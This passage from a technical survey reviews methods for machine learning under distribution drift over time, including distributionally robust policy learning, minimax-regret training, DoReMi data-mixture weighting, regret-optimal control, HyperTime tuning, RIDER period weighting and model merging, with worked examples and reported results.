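| Clients who find work, by group | 90% and 10% | 55% and 55% |
| Average | 50% | 55% |
| Worst case if clients and outcomes may both change | 28% | 33% |
| Worst case if only outcomes may change | 37% | 33% |

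In the worst joint shift for programme A, the group it serves well shrinks from 50% to 32% of clients. An agency that can see who its clients are doesn't need to guard against this change, and once it is excluded, programme A has the better worst case. For yes-or-no outcomes, the joint worst case depends only on the average success rate, so guarding against joint shifts selects the same policy as ignoring drift, much as Hu and colleagues found for classification errors.

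The preference for programme A also depends on the choice of relative entropy, under which a 90% success rate can fall only to 74% but a 55% rate can fall to 33%. Real drift won't necessarily reduce the higher rate by less than the lower one.

To estimate a policy's worst-case value, one doesn't have to search through distributions. For a person with details x and an action a, the lowest expected reward within the limit is

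$$\max_{\alpha > 0}\left\{-\alpha \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-Y/\alpha} \mid x, a\right] - \alpha\delta\right\}.$$

Wang, Ren and colleagues use an equivalent form with two unknown functions that regression methods can estimate. The past records show rewards only for the actions taken, so the procedure has to correct for how people chose them.

1. Split the records into at least three parts.
2. On one part, estimate the probability of each past action given a person's details, and the functions that describe the worst case.
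3. On a second part, fit a regression that predicts the worst-case term from those details.
4. On a third part, average the regression's predictions. Correct them with its errors on records where the past action matches the policy, giving more weight to actions that were unlikely.
5. Rotate the parts, average the results, and choose the policy with the highest estimated value.

The estimator is doubly robust, meaning that errors in the action probabilities and in the regression enter as a product, so modest errors in both have little effect. The learned policy's regret, here the gap between its worst-case value and that of the best permitted policy, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on that rate. The theorem requires a large enough sample, a minimum probability for every past action, and records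 that contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and the rewards. It also takes $\delta$ as given, and Wang, Ren and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends heavily on the choice of $\delta$.

They used simulated data with three actions to compare their method with one that guards against joint shifts. The table gives the worst-case average reward with 19,500 training records.

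| Limit $\delta$ | Guarding against changed outcomes only | Guarding against joint changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.231 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.062 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.022 |

These large gains are in the quantity that the new method maximises. In a second test, Wang, Ren and colleagues made random changes of size 0.1 to the rewards in 100 test sets and recorded the lowest average reward. The new method scored 0.217 and the joint method 0.202, a gain of only 7%. If they drew the changes separately for each case, as their notation suggests, many would have cancelled out, making the test milder than one with drift in a single direction.

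The new method also did better on records from a French experiment with public and private job counselling, though again by its own worst-case measure and without data from a later period. Neither test included a policy trained without robustness, so they don't show how much performance the protection sacrificed when nothing changed.

### Known averages

Sometimes the only information about the target period is a few summary figures. *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information* (Sutter, Krause and Kuhn, 2021) considers a producer who expects a recession to cut average demand by at least a certain percentage. The method first finds the distribution that is closest to the past data in relative entropy among those that fit the known facts. It then guards against all distributions near that one that also fit those facts.

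Suppose demand was 100, 200 or 300 units equally often, and a shop expects the average to fall from 200 to at most 160. The smallest adjustment that meets this expectation gives the three levels probabilities of about 55%, 29% and 15%. With the newsvendor example's costs (4 per missing unit, 1 per leftover unit), the best order falls from 300 to 200. Under the adjusted probabilities, this change lowers the expected cost from 140 to 117. The second step adds a margin for having few records.

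With N records and a ball of radius r, the chance that the true expected loss exceeds the calculated worst case falls roughly as $e^{-rN}$. Sutter and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, no other method based on the same adjusted data can give a tighter upper bound on the expected loss with the same reliability. The guarantee for finite samples is much looser, and with three demand levels and r = 0.05 it requires about 420 records for 95% reliability.

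The method was tested on 303 heart patients after training on 20 of them, drawn from the oldest fifth of the men. For some radii, it misclassified about as few patients as a model trained on all 303. The method was given the average of every input, and of the outcome, to within 0.001. A hospital could calculate such averages for its current patients' inputs, but it would seldom know the average outcome that precisely in advance.

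### When an excluded shift occurs

Each method makes the model less conservative by adding an assumption, and its guarantee no longer holds if that assumption is false. Suppose the group served well by programme A falls from half of the agency's clients to a fifth. Programme A then finds work for 26% of clients, below its supposed worst case of 37%, even though neither group's chances have changed. Programme B still finds work for 55%. If the recession never comes, the shop's order of 200 has an expected cost of 167, compared with 100 for its old order of 300.

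Agreement with the known facts is not always enough for a guarantee to hold. Sutter and colleagues' guarantee is for the adjusted distribution closest to the past data, but the real distribution may have the same averages and a different shape. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo's guarantee requires the new outcome relation to be a mixture of old ones. Xiong and colleagues make a similar assumption for ADAPT and say that a new pandemic would need other safeguards.

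Users have to rule out some shifts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* shows that source data are of no use to a decision-maker who wants a guarantee but knows nothing about how far the target lies from the sources. Some exclusions are easier to check than others. The agency can count its clients every week and switch programmes if the mix changes. A hospital that has ruled out a change in the relation between treatment and survival has to wait for outcomes to learn that it was wrong.

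## Measuring each period's loss against the best attainable

Excluding implausible futures makes robust training less conservative, and changing how it compares the remaining periods can too. Worst-period training concentrates on the period with the highest loss. That loss may be high because the model fits the period worse than it could, or because the outcomes are so noisy that no model could do much better. Subtracting the lowest attainable loss in each period from the model's loss gives the regret, which measures only the avoidable part. The studies below compare regret, except for the language-model studies, which use prediction loss and accuracy, and the last study, which measures extra cost.

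### A noisy period and a neglected one

Suppose a model predicts a single number under squared loss. The number has mean 0 and noise variance 1 in period A, and mean 1 and noise variance 4 in period B. Predicting c gives expected losses of

$$L_A(c) = 1 + c^2, \qquad L_B(c) = 4 + (c-1)^2.$$

Period B has the higher loss for every $c$ between 0 and 1, so worst-period training minimises the loss in B alone, which gives a prediction of 1. The regret is $c^2$ in A and $(c-1)^2$ in B, and minimising the larger of the two gives 0.5. The table also includes average-loss training on a record in which nineteen periods out of twenty resemble A.

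| Method | Prediction | Loss in A | Loss in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 0.05 | 1.00 | 4.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 0.5 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Worst-period training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Moving the prediction from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss in B by 6% and raises the loss in A by 60%. That is a poor trade for most purposes, but it can be the right one for a firm that would go bankrupt if its loss exceeded 4.1, even though noise causes most of the loss.

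Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) give the general condition for linear regression in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*. Worst-period training chooses one period's own best model if that model's loss in its own period is at least as high as its loss in every other period. In the example, predicting 1 has a loss of 4 in B and 2 in A, so the condition holds. A smaller difference in noise moves the prediction only part of the way towards B's best prediction of 1. If the variance in B were 1.5, worst-period training would predict 0.75.

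The best attainable loss can easily differ between periods in dated records. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* proves that if two groups of patients come from the same population, the best attainable loss is no higher for the group with more recorded tests. Hospitals tend to add tests over the years, so the oldest records may have the highest attainable loss. Worst-period training would then concentrate on the years that least resemble the future. Yao and colleagues did not include a regret version in Wild-Time, so it is unclear whether differences in noise contributed to the method's poor results there.

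### The guarantee for minimax regret

*Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts* had already proposed minimising worst-case excess loss in 2021, with stock control as an example. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, developed the theory for machine learning. With periods as the possible distributions, their objective is

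$$\min_\theta \max_t \left[L_t(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} L_t(\theta')\right].$$

This approach compares the loss in each period with the best loss attainable in that period, whereas regret in Rosenfeld and colleagues' repeated game compares the learner with one fixed model for all rounds.

Agarwal and Zhang consider a finite list of possible futures. Each is a reweighting of the training distribution in which no kind of case is more than B times as common as it was in training. With n training records, the trained model's regret in every listed future is at most the lowest worst-case regret that any model can attain, plus an error of order $B/\sqrt{n}$. So the guarantee is strong only if a single model can come close to the best attainable loss in every future. In the two-period example, no amount of data can bring the worst regret below 0.25.

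For squared loss and a convex class of models, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to B/n, so a hundred times as many records reduce it by a factor of 100 instead of 10. Agarwal and Zhang prove that DRO on raw loss can't match this rate in general, because an estimate of a loss fluctuates with the noise in the outcomes. Subtracting another model's loss on the same records cancels much of that noise.

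They recommend regret when noise levels differ and consider raw loss reasonable when the levels are similar. They also give an example in which raw loss leads to the better choice. The table sets their $\epsilon$ to 0.01.

| Model | Loss in period 1 | Loss in period 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

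Minimax regret selects the second model, although the third is much better in period 2 and only 0.01 worse in period 1. This happens because the first model, though a bad choice under either rule, has zero loss in period 1, which sets a benchmark far below the other two models' losses. Without the first model, the worst regrets of the second and third are 0.5 and 0.01, and minimax regret selects the third. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that such cases may arise in practice from overfitting, when a model looks perfect in one period because it has memorised that period's records.

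### Regret and explained variance

The maximin effect, which maximises explained variance in the worst period, also removes the effect of noise. It subtracts the loss of a model that ignores the inputs, while minimax regret subtracts the loss of each period's best model. Mo and colleagues show that the choice between these baselines changes the answer considerably. Suppose a predictor with variance 1 has a coefficient of 1 in one period and 3 in another.

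| Method | Chosen coefficient | Explained variance when the true coefficient is 1 | Explained variance when it is 3 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin effect | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Minimax regret | 2 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Subtracting 2 from both true coefficients makes them −1 and 1, and both methods then choose 0. The minimax-regret answer has moved by exactly 2, as an ordinary regression coefficient would, but the maximin answer has moved by only 1. Mo and colleagues see no clear reason to pull coefficients towards zero when the problem is variation between groups, but a user who must never do worse than having no model does have one. Minimax regret doesn't offer that protection, and its original coefficient of 2 explains none of the variance in the weaker period.

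When inputs have the same covariance in every period, the minimax-regret coefficients are the centre of the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the periods' coefficients (with one predictor, the midpoint of their range). Unless all periods agree, the most extreme ones together determine this centre, however many ordinary ones lie between them. If nineteen years have a coefficient of 0 and one has 10, minimax regret chooses 5. Using regret therefore removes the method's sensitivity to noisy periods, but not to unusual ones.

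### Estimating the best attainable loss

Nobody knows the lowest attainable loss in a period, so it has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate can undo the benefit. In the two-period example, estimating the lowest loss in B as 3 instead of 4 makes the regret in B look larger by 1, and the method predicts 1, as worst-period training does. An estimate of 5 makes it predict 0 and ignore B. If the noise is normally distributed, an estimate from a separate set of about 30 records has a standard error of about 1, so errors of this size would be common.

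For a simple model, computing the model's loss and the best attainable loss on the same records helps because the chance noise cancels. In the example, the estimated regret is then exactly the squared distance between the prediction and the period's recorded average. That average is still uncertain when there are few records. In Mo and colleagues' bound for linear regression, the sampling error depends on the smallest group, so nineteen years with 10,000 records each do not make up for a twentieth year with 100.

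This shortcut fails for a large network, which can fit almost any period's training records perfectly. Its lowest loss on those records is close to zero in every period, so subtracting it leaves nearly the same objective as ordinary worst-period training. The estimate has to come from records the network did not train on.

*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* uses nested cross-validation for this, in three steps.

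1. Split a group's records into parts and hold out one part at a time. Use the remaining parts to choose a type of model, by a second round of cross-validation, and to train it.
2. Average the losses on the held-out parts.
3. Subtract a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for small groups, because too high an estimate would hide a group's regret.

The results depended on how well the third step worked. The groups were patients with different sets of tests rather than time periods. On a US health survey of 17,005 adults, the researchers assigned tests to groups so that the attainable losses differed clearly. Their method had a worst-group regret of 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for the alternatives. On 920 heart patients from four hospitals that shared no tests, its regret was 0.219, worse than the alternatives' 0.178 to 0.201. The researchers suspect that the estimates for the smallest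 hospitals caused this. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin cut the estimated attainable loss from 0.237 to 0.027, so training treated almost all of that hospital's loss as avoidable.

Group DRO on raw loss also beat the regret method in one comparison, on the survey's original groups, whose attainable losses were close together. Its worst-group loss was 0.523 using only the tests that all groups shared, compared with 0.548 for the regret method using every test. The two methods used different inputs and networks, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. But it fits the theory that subtracting nearly equal amounts from every group gains little and adds estimation error.

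Measuring loss this way also takes more computation. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) train an extra model for each group alongside the main one and use its current loss as that group's standard. For convex losses, this converges at nearly the best possible rate, but a user with twenty yearly periods has to train twenty-one models. Zhang and colleagues also weight the groups' regrets to handle unequal sizes. Under suitable conditions, the excess loss in a group with $n_i$ records then shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n_i}$, so the guarantee for a short period is still weak but need not weaken the guarantee for longer ones.

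### DoReMi and the mixture of training text

The best-known use of excess loss is in deciding how much of a language model's training text should come from each source, such as web pages, books and computer code. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) automates this decision in three steps.

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture of sources.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with Group DRO. The groups are the sources, and each source's weight grows with the proxy's excess loss over the reference model. Record the average weights over the whole run.
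3. Discard both small models and train a large one in the ordinary way on text sampled according to those weights.

They applied this to the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, with small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion. The large model's accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was on average 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture. It needed 75,000 training steps to match the accuracy that the default mixture gave after 200,000. Finding the weights took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model.

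The new mixture raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's prediction loss still fell on all 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that training on text in between improves prediction on all sources. Using the proxy's raw loss instead of the excess loss gave a smaller gain in accuracy, which supports subtracting a standard.

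The robustly trained proxy was itself a poor model. The table gives log-perplexity, the average loss in predicting the next piece of text, for models of two sizes.

| Model | Worst source, 280 million parameters | Average, 280 million | Worst source, 1 billion parameters | Average, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, default mixture | 2.39 | 2.32 | 1.94 | 1.87 |
| Robust training (the proxy) | 2.33 | 2.27 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
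| Ordinary training, DoReMi's mixture | 2.19 | 2.13 | 1.92 | 1.83 |

At 1 billion parameters, the proxy did worse than the default model on every source, including the worst one, which robust training is meant to protect. DoReMi's success therefore supports using Group DRO to choose data, but is only weak evidence for using the robust model itself.

DoReMi's standard is also weaker than the best attainable loss, because it comes from one reference model trained on all the sources. If the reference model in the two-period example predicts 0.25, minimising the worst excess loss over it gives 0.25 again, since any other prediction does worse than the reference in A or in B. A proxy of the same size as its reference could likewise reach zero excess loss by matching its predictions. The useful information is probably which sources the proxy learns slowly before it reaches that point.

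Later studies found smaller benefits and some practical problems. *Chameleon* (2025) cites reports that DoReMi's weights are unstable or hard to reproduce, and found that computing them added more than 10% to the compute needed to train a model with 684 million parameters. *DataFlex* (2026) used DoReMi to choose training data for Llama-3.2-3B. Log-perplexity fell from 3.409 with the natural mixture to 3.358, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 25.17% to 25.62%. Both accuracies are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the small improvement in log-perplexity is more informative. *DataFlex* also found that DoReMi favoured the sources with the most text, although the method is meant to protect neglected groups.

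Newer methods have outperformed DoReMi. *TANDEM* (2026) reports clearly better results than DoReMi and other baselines when training text is scarce, and comparable results when it is plentiful. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) found that DoReMi's weights oscillated during training and that its search used over 87 times as much computation as the paper's own method. That method also had the highest average accuracy of the automated methods tested, at 48.5%.

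All these studies group text by source rather than date, so they provide no direct evidence about temporal drift. As of late 2026, no study seems to have applied DoReMi to time periods. News and scientific papers would be easy to group by date, but DoReMi would still choose its weights from past text alone, so it could not tailor them to later events or vocabulary.

### Control under a budget for drift

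The clearest use of regret for drift over time is in control research. In *Regret-Optimal Linear-Quadratic Control under Distributional Drift*, Fiechtner and Blanchet (2026) study a controller that acts repeatedly on a system exposed to random disturbances. The system responds linearly to actions and disturbances, and the cost is quadratic. The disturbances start from a known reference distribution, but their mean and variance may change at every step.

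Two budgets limit the drift. For a single disturbance with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ at step t, and equal weights on all steps, the first budget requires

$$\sum_t \left[(\mu_t-\mu_{t-1})^2 + (\sigma_t-\sigma_{t-1})^2\right] \le \delta^2.$$

Because the changes are squared, gradual drift can go further than a sudden jump. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a constant standard deviation, the mean may jump once by 0.1, or move by 0.05 four times and end up 0.2 away. The second budget limits how far the distribution strays from the reference and for how long. It counts the distance at each step and can also count the accumulated deviation, in which case shifts in one direction use more of the budget than shifts that offset each other.

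Regret here is the controller's expected cost minus that of the best controller that knows the whole sequence of distributions but not what each disturbance will be. Fiechtner and Blanchet show that this regret equals a weighted average of squared differences between the two controllers' actions. The controller therefore has to use past disturbances to predict what the informed controller would do now. They restrict the search to controllers that respond linearly to past disturbances, and solve the resulting problem exactly as a semidefinite program, a standard kind of convex optimisation. The same approach need not be exact for worst-case cost, so regret is the easier objective to optimise here.

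They tested the method on the simulated sale of a million shares in 20 trades, starting at $100 a share. Selling quickly depresses the price, but selling slowly exposes the seller to price changes. In the reference distribution, price changes between trades have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 12 cents. The first budget has $\delta = 0.1$, and the second is set so that a permanent shift of 10 cents in the mean uses up both budgets. The table gives results for three controllers in millions of dollars. The first column of results shows proceeds after a penalty for risk.

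| Controller | Proceeds less risk penalty, no drift | Worst regret, one permanent shift at the start | Worst regret, drift within the budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the reference distribution | 99.888 | 1.386 | 2.153 |
| Lowest worst-case regret for one permanent shift | 99.776 | 0.438 | 2.258 |
| Lowest worst-case regret for drift | 99.761 | 0.823 | 1.019 |

The drift-aware controller's worst regret was 53% lower than the reference controller's. When nothing changed, preparing for drift cost $127,000, or 0.13% of the objective. If the only possibilities are no drift and the drift that is worst for the reference controller, the drift-aware controller is better on average when the chance of drift is above about 10%.

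Under drift, the controller designed for one permanent shift had a higher worst regret than the controller with no protection. It estimates a constant mean by weighting all past price changes equally, so it probably keeps acting on outdated changes. The drift-aware controller, which responds most strongly to the latest changes, had lower regret than the permanent-shift controller when the mean declined steadily or fluctuated, but higher regret when the mean stayed 10 cents above the reference.

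These conditions favour the method, because the worst regrets are calculated over exactly the drifts the controller was designed for, and real prices may exceed either budget. Fiechtner and Blanchet did not test a controller that minimises worst-case cost, so the gains show that allowing for drift helps, but not how much of the improvement comes from using regret.

### The price of robustness without drift

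In *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, Martin and Belgioioso (2026) study how much worse a robust controller performs when the distribution of disturbances does not drift. They draw N samples from a fixed distribution, place a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around them, and minimise the worst-case cost within the ball. They then compare the resulting controller's true cost with that of a controller designed using the true distribution.

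If the ball contains the true distribution, the extra cost, as a share of the informed controller's cost, is at most

$$2\alpha^2\rho\,(2\beta+\rho),$$

where $\beta$ is the largest standard deviation of the sampled disturbances in any direction, and $1/\alpha$ is the smallest standard deviation of the true ones. When both standard deviations are 1, the limit is 4% for a radius of 0.01, 42% for 0.1 and 600% for 1. It grows roughly in proportion to small radii and with the square of large ones. These figures are upper limits, and the actual price can be much lower.

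Martin and Belgioioso measured how much robustness adds to the true cost in simulations of a simple unstable system over five steps, with 50 to 50,000 samples. With 50 or 100 samples, a small radius reduced the true cost because it kept the controller from relying too heavily on a few unrepresentative disturbances, but larger radii raised it. With larger samples, every increase in the radius raised the cost. For radii above about 0.01, the added cost grew at about the rate the bound predicts.

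At large radii, controllers based on small and large samples performed almost the same, so collecting more data no longer reduced the performance lost to caution. A radius that helps with only 50 records can therefore worsen performance with no benefit in return as records accumulate, unless the user expects enough drift to justify it.

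## Simpler uses of dated data: tuning, weighting and recency

Training against a worst case is worthwhile only if simpler uses of the same dated records don't protect as well against drift. Users can tune an ordinary model on past periods, weight those periods by relevance, keep it up to date, or try to project its past changes forward. The comparisons below use accuracy or prediction error, not regret.

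### The worst period as a tie-breaker

Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the size of a network. Users normally choose the settings with the lowest average loss on held-out records drawn at random from the whole past. *HyperTime* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that this average can be a poor guide under drift. On an electricity data set, settings with almost the same validation loss had very different losses in a later period. The paper's method leaves training unchanged and uses the loss in the worst past period only to choose between settings whose average losses nearly tie.

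1. Divide the past into periods and measure each candidate's loss on held-out records from every period.
2. Keep the candidates whose average loss is within 1% of the lowest average.
3. Among these, choose the one with the lowest loss in its worst period.

Suppose there are three candidates and three periods.

| Candidate | Error in the three periods | Average error | Worst-period error |
|---|---|---|---|
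| A | 15%, 15%, 30% | 20.00% | 30% |
| B | 17.5%, 18%, 25% | 20.17% | 25% |
| C | 20%, 21%, 22% | 21.00% | 22% |

Tuning on the average selects A, and tuning on the worst period selects C. HyperTime sets its cut-off at 20% × 1.01 = 20.2%, which excludes C, so it selects B. Compared with A, B is 0.17 points worse on average but 5 points better in the worst period.

The theory behind the method assumes that one past period resembles the future, though nobody knows which. This is sensible for recurrent drift, but under a steady trend no past period resembles the future, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the third period is the one that resembles the future, C is the best candidate, but a 1% tolerance excludes it. The guarantee requires a tolerance wide enough to keep C, which here means 5%. The method would then select C, and the bound on future error would be about 22% plus an allowance for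 sampling error.

Zhang and colleagues tuned boosted decision trees on records of ships' engine power, simulated city temperatures and electricity. They tested on data from later periods, except for the ship data, which had a separate test set chosen to differ from the training data. The table gives the average loss over the test periods, then the loss in the worst period. Lower is better, and the units differ between rows.

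| Data set | Default settings | Best ordinary tuning | HyperTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship power | 1,240 / 1,936 | 1,476 / 2,404 | 1,109 / 1,397 |
| City temperature | 1.153 / 1.283 | 1.071 / 1.160 | 1.064 / 1.149 |
| Electricity | 0.170 / 0.219 | 0.174 / 0.217 | 0.165 / 0.211 |

Ordinary tuning did worse on average than the default settings on two of the three, presumably because it fitted the past too closely. HyperTime did best on all three, but its gains on temperature and electricity were small.

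Most of the improvement came from using dated validation sets, not from the worst-period tie-breaker. When Zhang and colleagues kept an ordinary search method and only replaced its random validation sets with dated ones, its average loss on the ship data fell from 1,476 to 1,169, which is 84% of the way to HyperTime's result. The tie-breaker did more for the worst test period on that data, lowering its loss from 1,669 to 1,397. On the electricity data, it made no useful difference to the worst period's loss (0.2112 with it, 0.2106 without). Tuning on the worst period alone did worse than HyperTime, as did putting the worst period first and the average second.

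On the Wild-Time tasks, HyperTime's average score was 1 to 7 points above that of average-loss training. But the baseline used fixed settings, so this comparison mostly measures the value of tuning. On the yearbook task, average-loss training scored 77.7%, three ordinary tuning methods scored 83.6% to 83.9%, and HyperTime scored 84.6%. In the worst test period, HyperTime led the best of those three methods by 0.9 points. The readmission result is especially doubtful because HyperTime raised accuracy from 48.0% to 54.8%, yet average-loss training scored 61.3% in the original benchmark. The comparison did not include group DRO.

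The number of training runs depends on how the user builds the validation sets. Cross-validation leaves out one period at a time and retrains on the rest, so 100 candidates and twelve periods take 1,200 runs. Holding out part of every period takes only 100. In both schemes, a model tested on an early period has also trained on later ones, which makes the test easier than forecasting.

### Weights for random drift

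HyperTime tunes the hyperparameters but still treats all past periods the same in training. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* proposes RIDER, which still minimises an average loss but weights each period by how informative it is likely to be about the next.

Its model of drift contains no adversary. It starts from one parent distribution and divides the possible cases into many small groups. In every period, each group becomes more or less common by a random factor W, and these factors are correlated over time. Some random futures will be bad for the model, but none is bad on purpose, so it makes sense to minimise the expected loss over all of them. If the past periods are equally large, the expected excess loss is proportional to

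$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(W_{T+1}-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k W_{T+1-k}\right)^2\right] + r\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k^2,$$

where $\beta_k$ is the weight on the period k steps before the target, and the weights add up to 1. The first term is small when the weighted past closely matches the next period. The second is sampling noise, which is smallest when the weights are equal. The number r falls as each period supplies more records.

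Suppose there are two past periods and W has a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring periods and 0.64 between periods two steps apart. Minimising the expression gives these weights.

| Sampling noise r | Weight on the latest period | Weight on the older period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 43% |

When samples are very noisy, the best rule is to pool all periods. When records are abundant and the correlations are simple like these, the best rule puts almost all the weight on the latest period, and a slightly richer pattern of correlation leads to exponential weighting. So three rules of thumb that practitioners already use are each optimal under some version of the model. Worst-period training is not one of them, because its weights depend on which period has the highest loss.

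In practice the correlations are unknown, so RIDER either tries mixtures of the three rules and keeps the one that performs best in cross-validation, or finds the weights that would have best predicted summary statistics of each past period from the periods before it.

The yearbook experiment described earlier, which used RIDER for a final round of training, is weak evidence that RIDER's weights help. The score of the model trained on average loss rose from 80.9% to 84.0%, but the experiment didn't test retraining the final layers with equal weights, so the extra training may explain some of the gain. With three runs per model, the gain is also only about one and a half standard errors.

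Financial data provided a fairer test of the weights themselves. The task was to predict next-day volatility for 15 stock indices from 2006 to 2012, a period that includes the financial crisis, with a new model trained every week. RIDER clearly beat both pooling and training on the latest ten weeks. It was no better than exponential weighting, which takes only a one-line formula, and its estimated weights looked much like exponential ones.

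RIDER's advantage is clearer when the most relevant period isn't the latest. In another experiment, the model predicted New York taxi rides in late December 2022 from the same weeks of 2019, 2020 and 2021. RIDER compared the Novembers of all four years to find which past year most resembled 2022. It usually gave no weight to 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and slightly more to 2019 than to 2021. The resulting predictions beat both equal weighting and training on 2021 alone. Worst-period training can't ignore an abnormal year in this way, and would have given 2020 the most weight if it had been the hardest year to predict.

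The theory treats the changes in different groups of cases as independent, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption. It is also meant for data from which the user has already removed trends and seasonal patterns, so it does not cover a steady rise in demand.

### How far back to look

After an abrupt change, the right amount of history depends on the date of the change, which the user may not know. Suppose daily demand has a standard deviation of 20 and its mean jumped from 300 to 400. If the jump was 100 days ago, averaging those 100 days gives a standard error of 2. If it was four days ago, the user has only four relevant days and a standard error of 10. Averaging the last eight days instead would give an estimate about 50 too low.

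Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* that one can do nearly as well as the best window without knowing the drift rate or the date of any jump. Mazzetto and Upfal had already achieved this in 2023 by looking for the longest recent window that appears stable. In the newer theorem, however, "nearly as well" allows for constants that multiply the error by more than 100 for 500 observations and 90% confidence, so the theorem describes how the error scales but not how large it will be.

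The newer method uses wavelets instead of a window. In its simplest form, it splits the record into an overall average and the differences between neighbouring blocks of time. It sets small differences to zero as probable noise, shrinks the large ones a little, and rebuilds the latest value from what remains. With observations of 8, 12, 21 and 19, it would keep the jump from the first pair to the second and discard the difference between 21 and 19. More elaborate wavelets can also follow smooth curves, which an average over a window flattens.

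To train a classifier, the method applies this procedure to each candidate's past losses and selects the candidate with the lowest estimated current loss. This takes one optimisation, whereas the window method needs a number that grows with the logarithm of the record's length. However, this method's bound is somewhat weaker than the window method's.

In simulations where the methods had to estimate the noise, the advantage of the smoother wavelets over the window method depended on the kind of drift. On a smooth signal with a noise level of 0.3, the window method had a mean squared error of 0.512, compared with 0.027 for the wavelets. On a signal that jumped at random between 0 and 1, the errors were closer, at 0.204 for the window method and 0.188 for the wavelets. At a noise level of 1, the window method had the lower error on the jumping signal, at 0.219 compared with 0.307.

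Baby and colleagues also tested the approach on 192 months of apartment sales in Dubai, where prices moved abruptly. Each month the procedure chose among ten models trained on windows of different lengths. With 1% of the records set aside for validation, the simplest wavelets gave a test error of 0.072, compared with 0.079 for a competing adaptive-window method. With 5% set aside, the window method was slightly ahead, at 0.072 against 0.074. Using data from earlier months therefore helps mainly when current validation data are scarce. The test sales came from the current month, so the experiment measures how quickly a model can adapt to drift rather than how well it anticipates it.

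### Updating, merging and extrapolating models

Keeping the model up to date is the most obvious defence, and it is surprisingly hard to beat. Madaan and colleagues trained a model on each period in turn, starting each time from the previous period's parameters, so the "latest model" in their comparison had learned from every period, with the most recent last. They asked whether they could use the stored sequence of past models to produce a better one for the future.

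They tried three ways of combining the stored parameters:

- Merging averages the parameters of past models.
- Downscaling multiplies the latest parameters by a number slightly below 1, in case the model has become too confident about current conditions.
- Extrapolation continues the most recent change. If $\theta_t$ is the latest set of parameters and $\theta_{t-1}$ the one before, the new set is $\theta_t + \alpha(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$.

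Only past data could influence $\alpha$ and the other settings. The table gives average accuracy over the following years on four Wild-Time tasks.

| Task | Latest model | Average of past models | Extrapolated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 92.6% | 87.3% | 81.8% |
| Satellite land use | 32.3% | 28.6% | 12.5% |
| HuffPost | 70.6% | 68.8% | 66.3% |
| arXiv | 47.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% |

Downscaling made no difference here, because the tuned multiplier was almost always 1. Average-loss training on all past data beat the latest model by half a point on the satellite task but trailed it by 4.5 points on arXiv. Group DRO did worse than the latest model on all four tasks, and worse than even the plain average of past models on three of them.

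The larger experiments, which did not include Group DRO, used monthly news from 2012 to 2016 and T5 language models with 70 million and 770 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word, so lower is better. In a test of the smaller model on two future years of news summaries, the latest model scored 7.58, the downscaled one 7.56 and the extrapolated one 9.27. Downscaling was the only technique that never made results worse on the news tasks, but its gain of 0.02 in this test is too small to be much of a defence against drift. By comparison, a model left unchanged since January 2012 had a perplexity about 30% higher than one updated every month.

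Extrapolation failed even when Madaan and colleagues used future data to choose the step size. The best step was often very small and sometimes negative, meaning that the model should have moved backwards. One cause is that different parameters can give a network the same behaviour. Swapping two hidden units, for example, changes the parameters but not the predictions, so the line between two models may not correspond to any real trend. In a simulated linear regression, where the parameters have a fixed meaning, the same kind of extrapolation worked well.

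Merging can work if the models are trained for it. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, train one model on the whole past, then fine-tune it on each period while penalising large changes, so that the resulting "experts" stay close together. They then forecast where the next expert would lie along the main directions of change. The final model is an average of the existing experts, weighted towards those nearest the forecast, so it stays within the range of past models.

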